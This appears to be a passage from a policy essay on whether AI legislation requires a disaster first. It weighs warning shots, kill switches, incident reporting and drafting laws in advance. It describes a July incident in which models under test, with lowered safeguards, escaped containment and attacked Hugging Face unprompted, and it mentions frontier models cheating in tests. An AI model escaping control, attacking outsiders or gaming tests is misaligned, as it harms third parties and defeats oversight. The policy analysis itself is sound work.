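Before July, some AI security experts told Kahn and Forlini that governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". Years of warnings had produced few binding rules, and the history of drug regulation supports the experts' view, since two of its largest steps followed poisonings and birth defects. Three Mile Island killed nobody, however, so the comparison is milder than it sounds. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University thought the July incident might not lead to regulation by itself, but could when combined with earlier shocks such as Anthropic's Mythos model. DeLeo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about disasters in general.

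Other safety advocates think political will can build without a disaster. They argue that concern has grown quickly in 2026, that job losses could add to it, and that politicians will take AI more seriously once they realise it could kill them too. The ozone treaty shows that governments can act on forecasts and measurements. California offers some evidence for the point about self-interest, since its legislators moved quickly on breach notification after a breach exposed their own payroll records. But each of them had received a letter about a breach that had already happened, and it is much easier to put off acting on a forecast.

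Advocates of this view sometimes cite nuclear weapons, whose importance governments grasped before anyone had detonated one. But governments responded first by racing to build them. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop most kinds of nuclear test only in 1963, after the near miss of the Cuban missile crisis and years of public worry about fallout. Alarm about AI could also lead to a race. Liu reports that senators at the September hearing disagreed about whether slowing AI would hand China the lead.

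#### Warnings that never come, or that nobody recognises

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht doubts that anyone should plan around a warning shot. Safeguards may stop amateurs from misusing AI, so the first visible attack may come from a determined, well-funded group and already be very large. Job losses may arrive too gradually to make headlines. Leicht also thinks near misses have little political effect.

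The July escape is partial evidence against that last claim. It did only limited damage, yet it made national news and legislators began work within a day. It will count against the claim in the end only if some of that work becomes law.

People may also not notice that AI caused a harm until attention has moved on. A cyberattack that relied on AI can look like the work of skilled human hackers, and investigators may need years to trace the source of a disease outbreak. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and suspected a leading AI company, but OpenAI didn't confirm its role until five days later. Confirmation would have taken longer if the company had been unable or unwilling to give it. Leicht therefore wants advocates to invest in finding out quickly whether AI was responsible for a harm.

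#### The wrong law

Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that July's incident is steering Congress towards the wrong fix, a kill switch. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the models' safeguards for the test, and Klonick thinks it also built the test environment badly. Klonick therefore blames a careless company rather than an overly powerful machine, which is the problem a kill switch addresses. Klonick prefers mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their models, security standards for internal testing, and liability for harm to outsiders.

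CNAS emphasises the models' behaviour instead. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and other tests have found that cheating is common among frontier models. The two explanations are compatible, since a careless company can also have a model that behaves in ways the company didn't intend. They also support some of the same rules, and CNAS too wants mandatory reporting, including for models that a company uses only internally.

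A simpler problem with relying on a kill switch is that a company won't use it if it hasn't noticed that a model has escaped. OpenAI apparently did not know that its models had reached Hugging Face until about a week afterwards, when Hugging Face described the attack. A reporting duty that starts only when the company discovers an incident has the same weakness, as breach notification does. CNAS proposes also requiring information about companies' monitoring, so that officials can judge whether a company would notice an incident.

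### Drafting before the window opens

The strongest argument for writing proposals in advance is that legislators under pressure use proposals that already exist, as they did with Britain's duty of care and the American drug amendments. Without a suitable draft, they may improvise, as Nova Scotia did.

A hasty rule on AI could also last a long time, because early choices can be hard to undo. Bommasani and colleagues draw this lesson from the development of the internet, and Klonick gives the example of cookie notices, which remain on websites although few people think they work well.

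A draft helps less if its supporters have left the hardest questions open. An incident is unlikely to settle a dispute like the one between Senate negotiators over who should test the models. Groups that want a law would therefore do well to agree beforehand on who does the testing, which companies the law covers, and whether it overrides state law. They could also copy the Montreal Protocol by including scheduled reviews and a simple way to tighten the limits. Companies can prepare drafts too, as Anthropic did with its own bill, and the best-prepared draft may not be the strictest.

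#### The cost of going early

Trying to pass a law too soon can make it harder to pass one later. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) looked back on two years that included the veto of SB 1047. Advocates had stressed the danger of AI-assisted pathogens, and they lost credibility when early evidence suggested that the current risk was limited. A law against future risks also imposes costs immediately, while nobody's life noticeably improves. The fight over SB 1047 left an organised opposition that Leicht expected to return.

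Leicht thought advocates should have focused on building government institutes with technical expertise, which attract less opposition and can advise when the next chance to legislate comes. Three Mile Island supports the emphasis on institutions, although the NRC's power to give orders probably mattered more than its expertise. Leicht was somewhat too pessimistic about legislation, since California and New York passed weaker frontier AI laws within about a year.

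### Where the comparison with earlier laws breaks down

In every earlier case, the legislature survived the harm. Learning from victims is a cruel way to make policy, but it can work when each disaster is small compared with the society that has to learn from it. If a model killed most people, there might be nobody left to campaign for a law, so the predictions drawn from these cases don't apply to a disaster on that scale.

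How much this matters depends partly on whether smaller incidents come first. Leicht accepts that the argument for waiting is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous in sudden jumps. At least one small incident, the July escape, has come before any catastrophe, but the rest may not arrive in order of size, and companies may not disclose them. CNAS quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who points out that companies face less pressure to reveal incidents that stay inside their own systems, so the public may be seeing only "the tip of the iceberg". For risks of this kind, the case for acting before there are victims is much stronger than it was for video rentals or intimate images.

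Smaller and more visible harms also compete for the same attention. In late September, as the Senate prepared to leave for the election, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass beforehand was a "relatively toothless" one on consumers' electricity costs. Voters can see those costs on their bills, but they can't see the risk of losing control of a model. Leicht warns that politicians could form their views on AI in response to a scandal over deepfakes or jobs, and that those views could already be fixed when a more relevant incident occurs.

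This competition isn't always harmful. Parents who lost children to chatbots and social media also signed the letter supporting New York's frontier law, and a campaign about one harm can recruit people for another. The effect also depends on what the smaller law creates. Reminders to take a break from a chatbot would do nothing to contain an escaped model, but independent auditors, a working incident-reporting system and a regulator with technical staff could help with both kinds of harm, even if Congress created them to protect children.
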